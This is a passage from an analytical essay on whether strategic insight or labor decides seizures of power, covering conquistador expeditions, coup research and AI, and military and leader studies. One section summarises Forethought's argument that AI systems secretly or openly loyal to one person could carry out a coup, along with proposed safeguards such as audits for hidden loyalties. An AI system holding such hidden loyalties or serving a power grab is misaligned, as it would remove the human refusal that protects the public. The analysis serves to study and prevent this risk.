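Copying also helps rivals, and the conquistadors gained so much from their method because their opponents hadn't heard of it. Pizarro captured Atahualpa the same way thirteen years after Moctezuma's arrest. But when the American navy arrived to open Japan in 1853, the Dutch had already warned the government, and Japan's ruler kept well away from the visitors. The Americans also wanted less than Pizarro did, so information was only part of the difference. Still, the ambitious state's neighbors can read the same books and rent similar models, which makes a well-known method far less useful against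 them.

The standard practice also left many decisions open, including whether Cortés should march to the coast in May 1520 or stay in the capital. Historians disagree about how much he himself contributed. Hennessy credits him with a vision of empire that set him apart from every other conquistador, while Stefan Rinke, whose book Dyck reviews, considers him a typical member of the minor gentry looking for a fortune. Much of the traditional story comes from letters Cortés wrote to justify himself to the king, so the evidence is probably biased toward Hennessy's view. Larger samples of battles provide better evidence of what individual commanders contribute.

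### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated being accused of cherry-picking. He had started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted a similar story from the same period, and found Albuquerque after a short search. This is some evidence of a pattern, but a search for successful conquerors leaves out the failures. When a listener at his 2020 talk asked about failed expeditions, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

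Historians describe more failures than that, and in many of them other people, rather than hunger, defeated the expedition. The cases below come from Kicza, Dyck and Hennessy.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Pedro de Mendoza on the Río de la Plata, 1530s | Disease, attacks and famine killed most of the expedition within a year |
| Pedro de Alvarado in the northern Inca lands, 1534–35 | He crossed the Andes in snow and found that other Spaniards had already founded Quito |
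| The Welsers, a German banking family, in Venezuela, 1528–56 | Their rule over the colony was short-lived |
| Pedro de Valdivia and his successors in southern Chile, from 1540 | The Araucanians remained unconquered until the 1880s |
| The Spanish war against the Chichimecs of northern Mexico | Forty years of fighting failed, and conciliation brought peace |
| Searches for El Dorado in Venezuela and Colombia | Many of the searchers died of thirst or from poisoned arrows |

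Alvarado's failure is especially informative because he had fought beside Cortés and knew the method as well as anyone alive. He also had ships, money and more than a thousand Indigenous people whom he had forced to come. He failed because of geography and because a rival got there first, and knowing how to capture an emperor didn't help him with either problem.

It is hard to estimate an expedition's odds from the successes alone. If 40 expeditions set out and each had a 5 percent chance of conquering an empire, at least two would succeed about 60 percent of the time. History books would mostly cover the successes, and a planner who read only about those would badly overestimate the next expedition's chances.

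Selection doesn't explain everything, though. Both of the largest empires in the Americas fell within about fifteen years, and so did smaller kingdoms such as that of the Chibchas in Colombia. Many expeditions failed, but few of the centralized states they attacked survived. One reason may be that the attempts kept coming. If each of ten expeditions had a 20 percent chance of success, an empire would have only an 11 percent chance of surviving them all.

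Spanish expansion was a kind of parallel search. Kicza notes that nobody coordinated the expeditions, and private investors bore most of the losses, so many could fail without much loss to the Spanish crown. This supports the parallel-labor view, but only in part, because the failures did little to warn the next target, whereas an ambitious state's neighbors today would hear about a failed attempt the same day.

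More bands did not always help. Hennessy contrasts Mexico, which one expedition conquered under coherent leadership, with Central America, where rival bands arrived from north and south between 1516 and 1524 and fought over the right to conquer it. A stable government took 20 years to emerge there. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rival bands, because the local peoples were also divided and the Spaniards had to fight them one at a time.

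The failures also show that the method depended on a ruler whom people obeyed, a tribute system that a newcomer could take over, and subjects who wanted a change. Nomadic peoples such as the Chichimecs had no emperor to capture, and the Aztecs had also failed to subdue them. A modern state resembles the Inca empire more than the Chichimecs because it has a treasury and a chain of command. But most modern governments also have a rule of succession, so if an attacker seized the president, a successor would soon take over.

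## Coups: why expectations can matter more than numbers

The officials and soldiers who would obey a captured president's successor can also overthrow a president themselves. In some coups, a few battalions have taken over a state with a much larger army. Coups are also better evidence than the Spanish conquests because researchers have counted the failed attempts. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with participants.

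His definitions affect the results. He defines a coup attempt as an open action by part of the military, police or security forces to overthrow the government, which excludes conspiracies that never got that far. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes him as counting an attempt as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week. A successful coup in this sense is a seizure of advantage, but the advantage may not last.

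### Battle, election or coordination game

Many writers treat a coup as a small battle, which the side with the stronger forces and better tactics should win. This model is associated with Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État*. Singh objects that both sides want to rule the country afterwards and would rather not wreck it. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), the historian Danny Orbach summarizes Singh's argument that the losing side therefore usually surrenders or flees instead of fighting to the end.

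Others treat a coup as a violent election, in which each side tries to convince undecided officers and politicians that its cause is right. A historian told Orbach that the 1944 plot against Hitler was Nazi Germany's last election. Only the generals could vote, and almost all of them chose Hitler. But most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers alive.

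Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Officers join the side they expect most other officers to join, even if they dislike that side.

If a coup is like a battle, more troops should help, and if it is like an election, more sympathizers should help. If it is a coordination game, neither helps unless it changes what officers expect of one another.

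### Ten commanders

Suppose ten commanders have equal forces, and a coup succeeds if at least six of them back it. Each commander cares more about being on the winning side than about who governs. Each therefore joins if they expect at least five of the other nine to join.

If all ten commanders expect five of the others to join, they all join, but if they expect only four, nobody does. The game has two stable outcomes. Either nobody joins because nobody expects the others to, or all ten join because they all expect it. In both cases the commanders' expectations turn out to be right, and none would gain by switching sides alone. A split is not stable. If six join and four stay out, for example, the four would rather be with the winners.

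Eight of the ten commanders might prefer the government and still join the coup, because each is certain only of their own opinion. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson uses this to explain how a minority can win. If two-thirds of an army know that they all support the government, the other third can't beat them. But if they don't know that the others agree, they can't safely ask, because that might expose them as opponents of the new rulers.

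Real commanders differ in how much reassurance they need. Suppose the first joins regardless, the second joins after one other has, the third after two others have, and so on. All ten join in turn. If the second commander instead waits for two others, the coup stops with one commander. The weapons are the same in both cases and the opinions are almost the same, so counting either would predict the result poorly.

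These examples assume that the commanders all know how many supporters a coup needs. Economists often assume instead that each person has slightly different private information about the government's strength, which can leave only one stable outcome. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, apply this approach to coups. If b is the gain from joining a successful coup divided by the loss from joining a failed one, joining pays when the chance of success is above 1/(1 + b). When private information is nearly exact, the government falls if the share of people needed to overthrow it is below

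b / (1 + b).

The limit is one-half when b = 1 and three-quarters when b = 3. A government that takes 60 percent of potential participants to overthrow would therefore survive in the first case and fall in the second. In this prediction, the outcome depends only on the government's strength and the participants' stakes, so managing expectations cleverly makes no difference. Baker and colleagues note that laboratory experiments have given only limited support to this way of predicting which outcome people reach, so the theory doesn't rule out either view.

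### Who succeeds

Singh found that coups succeed more often when higher-ranking officers lead them. He divides plotters into generals at the top, majors and colonels in the middle, and captains and everyone below them at the bottom. He argues that generals have the connections and authority to make a coup look finished almost as soon as it starts. That appearance can then attract the support the coup needs to succeed.

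*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) examined a separate set of coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. It found a large gap between plotters who already belonged to the political elite, for example as defense minister, chief of staff or member of a ruling military council, and those who did not.

| Leaders of the coup | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
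| Officers in the political elite | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| Other officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

Egypt shows why Albrecht and colleagues didn't go by rank. In 1952 Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led a successful coup from outside the elite, though a general, Naguib, took part. In 1954 Nasser was still a colonel, but he sat on the ruling military council and succeeded in pushing Naguib aside. They explain this second coup as a struggle inside the ruling group, whose members can coordinate more easily than outsiders.

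Sutton (2016) points out in a review, also titled *Seizing Power*, that the statistical case for Singh's theory rests on only two patterns, the effect of rank and a link between the outcomes of past and later coups. Rank may matter because generals command more force, as the battle model would predict. The figures alone can't rule this out, although it is majors and colonels who directly command the fighting units.

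The Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence against the battle model. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, all the high-level officers supported it, and it still failed. In Singh's account, as Orbach relates it, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment. The coup soon collapsed.

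Orbach calls Yeltsin's campaign misinformation, but the plotters may have been right to doubt their soldiers. They never went through with the attack, so nobody knows whether the soldiers would have obeyed. Either way, the plotters' senior rank and superior force were not enough once they stopped expecting others to obey.

### Cases that fit less well

In 2016, plotters in Turkey took over the state broadcaster and announced that they were in control, as Singh's theory seems to call for. President Erdoğan then reached the nation through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast matters less in a country with many sources of news, and that Singh was too quick to dismiss the role of civilians.

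Orbach also disputes Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo. Senior generals were divided at first, and some undecided officers considered joining. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the rebellion and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals did nothing. Because officers regarded him as divine, nobody important could keep supporting the rebels.

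A coordination game can account for this case. The emperor's order let each officer predict what all the others would do, but only because of what officers already believed about the emperor. Whose word could settle the matter therefore depended on ideology. The Strategy Bridge makes a similar point about legitimacy. A message that a coup has won may convince officers only if they already think the government deserves to fall.

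The theory can also become too flexible. In Ghana in 1967, plotters gained control of outgoing messages and discouraged senior officers from opposing them, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. Singh counts this as support for his theory because the coup nearly succeeded, while The Strategy Bridge concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging. If we infer good coordination from every success and bad coordination from every failure, the theory can fit any outcome and predicts little. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases also come from Ghana, as Orbach notes, so they may reflect one country's army more than coups in general.

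### Why about half of all coups succeed

Albrecht and colleagues list 238 successes among Singh's 471 coup attempts, a rate of 51 percent. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that this rate reflects the odds that plotters will accept, because they choose when to act and do so as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. The rate is therefore little evidence about the governments they attack, and it doesn't show that the average government has an even chance of surviving a coup.

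Suppose officers in each of two countries form 20 plots and act only if the chance of success is at least 50 percent. In the weaker country, ten plots meet that threshold and five succeed. In the stronger one, two meet it and one succeeds. The stronger country's government is much safer, but half of the attempts succeed in both countries. This would explain why attempts can become rarer while the success rate stays the same.

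The record fits this only roughly. Baker and colleagues also find a fairly stable rate from 1950 to 2021, but Pew Research Center (2017) counted 24 attempts in the decade to November 2017, and only a quarter succeeded. If each attempt had an even chance, so few successes would occur about 1 percent of the time. Plotters in those years may have misjudged their chances or accepted worse odds.

In Capozza's model, a coup's strength comes from arms, command and closeness to power. Adding people who bring none of these doesn't raise the chance of success, so even a large mob is different from a coup. Officers who might have stayed neutral hurry to take sides because the winners purge the losers. Fear of a purge helps the plotters up to a point, beyond which officers decide that such rulers aren't worth joining.

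The zero follows from Capozza's modeling assumptions, so it needs support from data. Baker and colleagues partly test it using years in which a country had at least one coup attempt.

| Kind of attempt | Years | Years with a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 559 | 305 | 55% |
| Popular or broadly supported | 82 | 71 | 87% |
| All | 839 | 376 | 45% |

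The top row is weak evidence because a successful conspiracy would probably be recorded as something else. Singh's definition excludes conspiracies, and without them the overall success rate is 59 percent. The bottom group is harder to reconcile with the idea that numbers add nothing, since broadly supported coups succeeded far more often than the rest. But crowds may have joined because a coup already looked likely to succeed, or officers may have waited until the government was deeply unpopular. In either case, numbers would accompany success without causing it. Popular support might also change what officers expect of one another, which would give numbers an indirect effect that Capozza's model omits.

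Capozza also holds that success rates are highest for the plotters with the least firepower. The advantage of elite officers fits this claim if generals and ministers control troops less directly than colonels do. But enlisted men and junior officers also have little firepower, and Singh found that they do worst. Plotters with little firepower seem to do well only when they have command or access instead.

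If plotters choose their moment, the gap between 76 and 29 percent is also harder to interpret. Under Baker and colleagues' formula, someone who accepts a 29 percent chance must value success about 2.4 times as much as they fear failure. Someone who waits for a 76 percent chance may value it only 0.3 times as much. A defense minister already has a good position to lose, while a captain may have no other route to power. Part of the gap could therefore come from captains accepting worse odds, rather than from generals being better at coups.

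### Insight or position?

Coups are good evidence that numbers alone don't decide who wins, since a minority can defeat a majority that doesn't know its own strength. They are much weaker evidence that winning depends on rare strategic ability. The idea of appearing to have won already is old and widely known, like the Spanish practice of capturing the local ruler, but most plotters lack the standing to make others believe they have won. A defense minister who announces a change of government is more believable than a captain who reads out the same words.

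None of these datasets measures how good the plotters' judgment was, so we can't use them to estimate how much judgment helps among plotters in similar positions. It probably helps somewhat, since eighty-three coups from outside the elite succeeded, and Singh attributes the failure of Hugo Chávez's attempt in Venezuela partly to a garbled message. Choosing the moment also takes judgment, but if Capozza's argument is right, much of its value wouldn't appear in the data, because plotters who judged the odds well would call off hopeless attempts.

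More copies would help the ambitious state less here than with voters. Even if the copies privately convinced every officer in a neighboring army, the officers would still lack common knowledge, which requires each of them to know that the others are convinced and that the others know this too.

The state's rivals face a coordination game too. Suppose each of the five neighbors will resist only if at least two others do. All five resisting is stable, and so is all five giving in. The neighbors may together be stronger than the state in both cases, so their total resources don't determine which one happens. A treaty that commits them in advance to resist could settle it, and they would need no special insight to see the need for one.

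### If AI replaced the people a coup needs

Everyone who has staged a coup has needed other people to go along with it. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In mature democracies, soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so coups are rare. Machines that did the same work and obeyed one person would not refuse to take part in a coup he or she ordered.

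Suppose that autonomous systems that obey the head of state replace the forces of six of the ten commanders. The head of state then has the six units a coup needs without persuading anyone, and the other four commanders' expectations no longer affect the result. Labor has replaced coordination, and the systems matter because they do work that people could have refused to do.

Forethought describes three sources of risk. AI systems could be openly loyal to an institution's leader, they could be secretly loyal to someone, or a few people could have sole access to the most powerful AI. Loyal systems would mainly replace human cooperation. Sole access could also give those people better political strategy than anyone else has, so this part of the argument depends on insight as well as labor.

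In the AXRP interview, Davidson says he thinks a coup could succeed with only 10 percent of the systems loyal to it if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. AI might also make it easier to keep power afterwards. He mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because too much of society would not work with it. A government that could replace the people who refused with machines would have less reason to give way.

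If this is right, past coups are a poor guide to future ones, because Singh's theory explains how people behave when each is unsure what the others will do, and that wouldn't apply to machines that obey one person. But Forethought says that all three risks require AI far more advanced than existed in 2025, and that the first two also require wide use of AI in governments and armies. Being good at writing code doesn't enable AI to guard a ministry, and armies have reasons to be cautious about machines that can. Forethought replies that competition or war could push armies to deploy such machines quickly, and that a coup might need only part of the force.

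People would also have to build, approve, buy and deploy the machines before anyone could use them this way. Officials might be able to stop the purchase of a system that obeys only the president if many of them objected together, but anyone who objected alone might lose their job. The coordination game would then take place in the years before the coup instead of on the day, and the history of coups would still be relevant to it. Secret loyalties are especially worrying because officials can't object to a loyalty they don't know about. Forethought therefore recommends that outside auditors examine AI systems for hidden loyalties.

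Because AI copies are the same, they could protect a government as well as threaten it. Human soldiers decide individually, so a plotter can win over some and hope the rest follow. If every copy reliably refuses illegal orders, the plotter can't start with a few willing ones. But a flaw in the training may affect every copy. Forethought also warns that it may be hard to specify what a law-abiding system should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law is.

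Rivals with similar AI could also resist. Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country in which everyone had equally powerful systems. But it expects access to become concentrated, because development is expensive and AI may speed up the leader's own research. As of April 2025, only three companies had ever led a difficult science benchmark, though even three are enough to check one another. Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers, so that no single company's systems control the whole force. Someone planning a coup would then again be unsure which units would obey.

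## Wars and rulers: production, generalship and the measured effect of leaders

Soldiers in a war between states mostly follow orders, so numbers should count for more there than in a coup. The British engineer Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, tried to calculate how much more, starting with a comparison of swords and guns. With swords, each man usually fights one opponent, and a general who brings twice as many men can't get many more of them into the fighting line. With guns, everyone in range can fire at the same enemy, so the larger force inflicts losses faster than it takes them, and its advantage grows as the smaller force shrinks.

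Let b and r be the numbers of fighters in a blue and a red force, and let k and c measure how often one blue or one red fighter hits an enemy. Then

blue losses per minute = c × r

red losses per minute = k × b

and it follows that kb² − cr² stays constant throughout the fight. A force's strength is therefore the average effectiveness of its units times the square of their number, as *A Monte Carlo Model of Lanchester's Square Law* restates the rule. An army that is outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to hold its own.

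Suppose 100 fighters meet 100 equally good ones, who arrive in two separate groups of 50. Of the first 100, √(100² − 50²), or about 87, remain after the first fight and about 71 after the second. If all 200 had met at once, the two sides would have destroyed each other. With swords, the 100 would lose 50 men in the first fight and start the second on equal terms, so dividing the enemy would gain them nothing.

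Under the same law, a smaller force can offset its disadvantage by dividing the enemy. In one of Lanchester's examples, 1,000 soldiers face 1,400 and should lose badly. If they can fight the 1,400 in two separate halves, about 714 of the 1,000 survive the first fight and meet the remaining 700 on nearly even terms. Lanchester also applied the law to Admiral Nelson's plan for the battle of Trafalgar in 1805. Nelson expected to have 40 ships against 46, a strength of 1,600 against 2,116 in a single engagement. He planned to cut the enemy line in two and send 32 ships against one half while eight delayed the other. That gives the British a strength of 32² + 8² = 1,088 against 23² + 23² = 1,058, a slight advantage.

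Lanchester's square law supports both sides of the debate about copies. A hundred times as many guns have ten thousand times the fighting strength, whereas a hundred times as many copies doing research may count as only ten times as many (λ = 0.5). But the guns have this advantage only if they can all reach the same target, so one decision about where to fight can cancel much of it.

Lanchester accepted that no equation could include morale or training. His model also leaves out reinforcements, which matter a great deal in a long war. If the enemy in the first example keeps sending groups of 50, the 100 fighters destroy three groups, and the fight with the fourth leaves no survivors on either side. A commander who always catches the enemy in groups of 50 can therefore destroy 200 opponents with 100 fighters, but still loses to a country that can raise 300.

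### France in 1940

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on May 10, 1940. Each side had roughly 3.3 million troops. The Allies had more than 3,000 tanks to Germany's 2,400 and nearly twice as many guns, while Germany had more aircraft in action. France nevertheless signed an armistice on June 22.

Germany originally planned to attack through central Belgium, where the Allies expected an attack and planned to meet it. General Erich von Manstein argued for a main attack farther south, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, and Hitler adopted a version of this plan in February. Seven of Germany's ten armored divisions went through the Ardennes toward one of the weakest parts of the French line, while an attack in the north drew the best French and British armies into Belgium. The Germans crossed the Meuse on May 13 and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off those armies.

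This is a better case for strategic insight than either of the American conquests, judged by what would have happened if the planners had chosen differently. The two sides were comparable, disease played no part, and the original plan would have sent the German army straight at the strongest Allied forces. The decisions also depended on each other. The Ardennes attack could succeed only if the Allies moved north, and the northern attack was useful mainly because it made them do so. The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, helped the Germans by sending a reserve army to the Netherlands.

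The plan was also a gamble. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser describes more than 41,000 vehicles crowded onto four routes through the hills, where Allied bombers could have done terrible damage if sent in time. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, he gives much of the credit for its success to luck and to field commanders such as Heinz Guderian, who pressed on when his superiors wanted him to stop. Ernest May gives more weight to judgment in *Strange Victory*, arguing that the Allies were stronger but lost because the Germans correctly predicted their response, while Allied leaders ignored signs of an attack through the Ardennes. Robert Doughty's *The Breaking Point* puts more of the blame on French doctrine, which required slow, centrally controlled battles and left local commanders unable to react.

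These explanations are compatible, but they differ on how much a better planner could have helped. May's account implies that a better French forecast could have saved the country, while Doughty's implies that it might not have been enough, because the army couldn't have acted on it quickly.

In December 1944 Germany attacked through the Ardennes again, with much the same idea as in 1940. It again achieved surprise, and it aimed to split the Allied armies by reaching Antwerp. The offensive failed within weeks. Germany no longer had the resources that had backed the 1940 attack. It was short of fuel, and Allied aircraft controlled the sky whenever the weather cleared.

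### The war that Germany lost

Germany's early victories were large enough to end most wars. In 1941 its armies took roughly three million Soviet prisoners, many of them in encirclements like the one in France. But the Soviet Union kept raising new armies, much as the enemy in the example kept sending groups of 50. It mobilized about 34 million people during the war, around twice as many as Germany.

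The gap in production was larger. These are approximate numbers of military aircraft built in a year, in thousands.

| | 1942 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 15 | 40 |
| Britain | 24 | 26 |
| Soviet Union | 25 | 40 |
| United States | 48 | 96 |

The three Allies built more than six times as many aircraft as Germany in 1942. Germany more than doubled its output by 1944 but was still behind by four to one. The Allies also had to fight Japan, which reduces the gap somewhat. Aircraft are of little use without fuel and trained pilots, and Germany lacked both by the end.

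Historians disagree about how much these totals explain. John Ellis argued in *Brute Force* that Allied commanders were often clumsy and won because their material superiority made up for it. Richard Overy's *Why the Allies Won* argues that the outcome was still uncertain in 1942, and that the Allies had to learn to turn their factories' output into armies that could beat the German one. Ellis's view fits the later years better, because by 1944 the Allies could replace everything they lost in a defeat and Germany couldn't.

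Germany also caused much of the gap itself. It invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 while still at war with Britain, and declared war on the United States that December. The Americans were already arming Germany's enemies and would probably have joined the war eventually, so the invasion of the Soviet Union is the stronger example. Against Britain alone, Germany would have had a much smaller deficit in aircraft and a large advantage on land. Production decided the war between the two coalitions, but a few decisions largely determined who was in them. An ambitious state with ten million copies could make the same mistake by frightening its five neighbors into an alliance.

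### Do generals matter?

The military historian Nolan (2019) argues in *Do Generals Matter?* that generals matter far less than most military history suggests. In his view, a superior general may win a battle or a campaign, but attrition decides long wars between major powers. Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae, Napoleon won at Austerlitz, and Germany won almost everywhere from 1939 to 1941, but all three lost their wars. Their opponents absorbed early defeats, found allies, mobilized their economies and kept fighting.

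His essay supports this with examples rather than a count, and it is mainly about major wars among great powers. Other wars fit his argument less well. Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and Otto von Bismarck, its chief minister, then offered mild terms so that Austria wouldn't join Prussia's next enemy. France in 1940 also had no time to mobilize for a long war. Attrition favors the side with more resources only if that side survives the opening campaign, which usually requires distance, a sea or a strong defense.

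Nolan's argument also allows that strategy matters above the level of the battlefield. The leaders he calls wiser avoided decisive battles, built coalitions and accepted a long war. He denies that brilliance in battle can make up for bad decisions about aims, allies and timing. On his account, an AI system that planned campaigns as well as Napoleon did would be much less dangerous than one that was good at choosing which wars to avoid.

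Biddle gives resources less weight. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorted theories of victory into three groups in his 2004 book *Military Power*. They credit greater numbers, better technology or force employment, which is how an army uses what it has. Biddle thinks the most important part of force employment since the First World War has been a set of methods he calls the modern system. Troops spread out, use cover, move in small groups while others suppress the enemy with fire, and defend in depth with reserves behind the front. An army that can't do this loses its soldiers to modern firepower before its numbers can have any effect.

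Biddle tested his theory on battles that should have favored rival explanations, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*. In Operation Michael in March 1918, the German army broke through British lines after years in which almost nobody had broken through on that front. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked in Normandy with far more tanks and complete control of the air, but they lost several hundred tanks against a deep German defense and did not break out. The third case was the American-led victory over Iraq in 1991. Biddle also used statistics and computer simulations, and his theory did better than explanations based on numbers or technology in every test.

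There is strong evidence that numbers alone predict battle outcomes poorly, but the relative importance of numbers, technology and force employment is less clear. According to a 2005 review of *Military Power*, Biddle gives force employment as big a role as the other two, which is a weaker claim than saying it matters more than either. Nor does winning a battle ensure winning the war, since the German defense at Goodwood succeeded but the Allies were in Paris within six weeks.

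Good force employment is also distinct from strategic insight, because it depends on thousands of sergeants and junior officers who can act sensibly without waiting for orders. Armies take years to train them, but copies of an AI system would all share the skill. Biddle's findings may therefore support the parallel-labor view more than the serial-insight view, even though he argues against judging armies by their size.

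### A lead that the United States did not use

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built them, cost about $2 billion and employed up to 130,000 people at once. Much of its work ran in parallel. Nobody knew the best way to enrich uranium, so engineers built plants for three methods and also made plutonium in reactors. Some of the work needed rare expertise. In 1944 physicists found that the simplest bomb design wouldn't work with plutonium from those reactors, so Los Alamos had to reorganize around a much harder design.

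From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it also made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods. This looked like a lead that could produce world domination, but in those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

One reason is that the lead was smaller than it looked. The American stockpile was 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later, 50 in mid-1948 and 170 in mid-1949. The army had sent most of its soldiers home, so it could not have occupied the Soviet Union or easily stopped a Soviet advance across Europe. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that it would not by itself force a surrender. At least for the first years of its monopoly, the United States was short of bombs, troops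 and plans for using them.

The United States also lacked political will. Its voters wanted peace, and few officials were ready to kill millions of people to prevent a future danger. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested using the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of nuclear weapons. The American government offered such control in 1946 without that threat, and the Soviet Union refused. Nobody can know whether the threat would have worked, and we can't infer from the restraint of one war-weary democracy what another government would do.

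The United States also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets had one in 1949, partly because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed the plutonium design to Moscow. A government that planned to use its monopoly in 1952 would have been too late. Copying the bomb took much less labor than the enormous amount needed to develop it.

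### What inbreeding reveals about kings

We can't separate a leader's ability from the circumstances in wars like these. Bismarck may have been a great strategist, or he may have only looked like one because Prussia was rising anyway. Swedish chief executives' scores have a related problem, because companies choose their leaders. Hereditary monarchs are more useful to study because they got the job regardless of ability.

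In *History's Masters* (2025), Ottinger and Voigtländer study 339 monarchs of 13 European states from about 1000 to 1800. They take ratings of each monarch's intellectual ability from Frederick Adams Woods, who compiled them from historical works more than a century ago. Within the same state, a monarch one standard deviation more able than another gained about 11 percent more territory during the reign. But historians may have called a monarch able because the state did well.

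To get around this, Ottinger and Voigtländer use inbreeding. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that it could harm their children's mental abilities. Carlos II of Spain was the son of an uncle and his niece, but so many of his ancestors had also married relatives that he was more inbred than a child of siblings would be. The calculation has two steps. Among rulers with the necessary records, one standard deviation more inbreeding went with ability about 0.29 standard deviations lower and with a loss of about 4.7 percent of territory. If inbreeding affected territory only through ability, a full standard deviation of ability was worth

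4.7 / 0.29 ≈ 16 percent

more territory in a single reign. It also raised the urban population by about 14 percent.

The main risk is that inbreeding and national decline had a common cause, for example if failing dynasties were more likely to marry cousins. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeat the analysis using only the inbreeding that came from marriages before the parents' generation, and get similar or larger estimates. This makes a common cause unlikely but doesn't rule one out.

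An effect of 16 percent per reign is large if it lasts. Ten successive rulers, each one standard deviation above average, would end with about 4.4 times the territory that average rulers would have. No dynasty came close to that, because ability varied from one heir to the next. An AI adviser that kept the same quality for centuries would avoid this problem, but so would its rivals' advisers.

Able monarchs fought fewer foreign wars but won a larger share of their battles. This suggests that they chose their wars well, and it fits Nolan's claim that choosing wars well matters more than the fighting. Ability made no detectable difference where parliaments or other institutions seriously limited the ruler's power. Apparently a ruler's good judgment, or at least bad judgment, affected results only when the ruler had the authority to act on it.

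The harm from inbreeding came mainly from the most inbred 30 percent of monarchs, so the results are better evidence that incapable rulers damage their states than that brilliant ones transform them. The results also don't isolate the effect of strategy, because abler monarchs improved public finances, law and order, and administration, any of which could have funded conquests. Ottinger and Voigtländer also measure averages over hundreds of mostly ordinary reigns, and a handful of moments like May 1940, when one decision had enormous consequences, would hardly affect those averages.

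### Leaders who died in office

To measure the effect of modern leaders on economic growth, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied deaths in office. Elections and coups often follow economic trouble, so a change in growth after them may have nothing to do with the new leader. A heart attack or a plane crash comes at a more or less random time. Jones and Olken found 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000 and whose countries had the necessary growth data. They then tested whether growth changed more around these deaths than it usually did in the same country.

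It did. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, which after a decade would make an economy about a sixth larger than it would otherwise have been. The effect appeared only in autocracies and was stronger where the autocrat faced fewer constraints, which resembles the result for monarchs. The sample for democracies included only 22 deaths, so a modest effect there could have gone undetected.

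The test detects unusual changes in either direction, so disastrous dictators would produce the same result as gifted ones. It doesn't identify which leaders were good or what they did differently. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in wars and found none, but wars are rare enough that a sample of 57 leaders' deaths might not reveal an effect. Growth is also a poor measure of strategy, since a country can grow quickly while its leader makes enemies of its neighbors.

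*Hit or Miss?*, a later paper by Jones and Olken (2009), compares successful assassinations of leaders with failed attempts. Whether an attempt succeeds is close to random, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar. Out of 298 attempts since 1875, 59 killed the leader. When the target was an autocrat, a move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after a death than after a failed attempt. An autocrat's survival therefore affects whether a country moves to democracy, but this is little evidence that autocrats made good plans, because a mediocre dictator who held a regime together would matter just as much by this measure.

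### Captains and generals

The military leaders whose effects are best measured are much more junior. *Frontline Leadership* (Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich, 2025) uses records of 2.2 million Union soldiers in the American Civil War. A captain led a company of about 100 men. The army executed only 147 of the roughly 220,000 soldiers who deserted, so captains had to rely on more than fear to keep their men together.

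Ferrara and colleagues first measured how well each captain prevented desertion in weeks without fighting, after allowing for the company's makeup, the date and the colonel in charge. Across 19 major battles, desertions on the day of battle and the two days after rose by 4.3 percent in companies whose captains were below the median and by 2.5 percent in the rest. A captain one standard deviation better lowered the chance that a soldier deserted on the main day of a battle by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 3.9 percent. To check that captains caused the difference, they looked at captains who died and were replaced. When the replacement was better, desertions in the next battle were about 7 percent lower.

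Captains explained more of the variation in desertion than colonels or generals did. Van Dam (2026), in *Frontline leaders are disappearing. The Civil War shows why that’s a problem*, reports that a captain had more than three times as much influence on desertion as any general. He concludes that an army with excellent captains and mediocre generals would be several times more effective than one with a brilliant general and poor captains.

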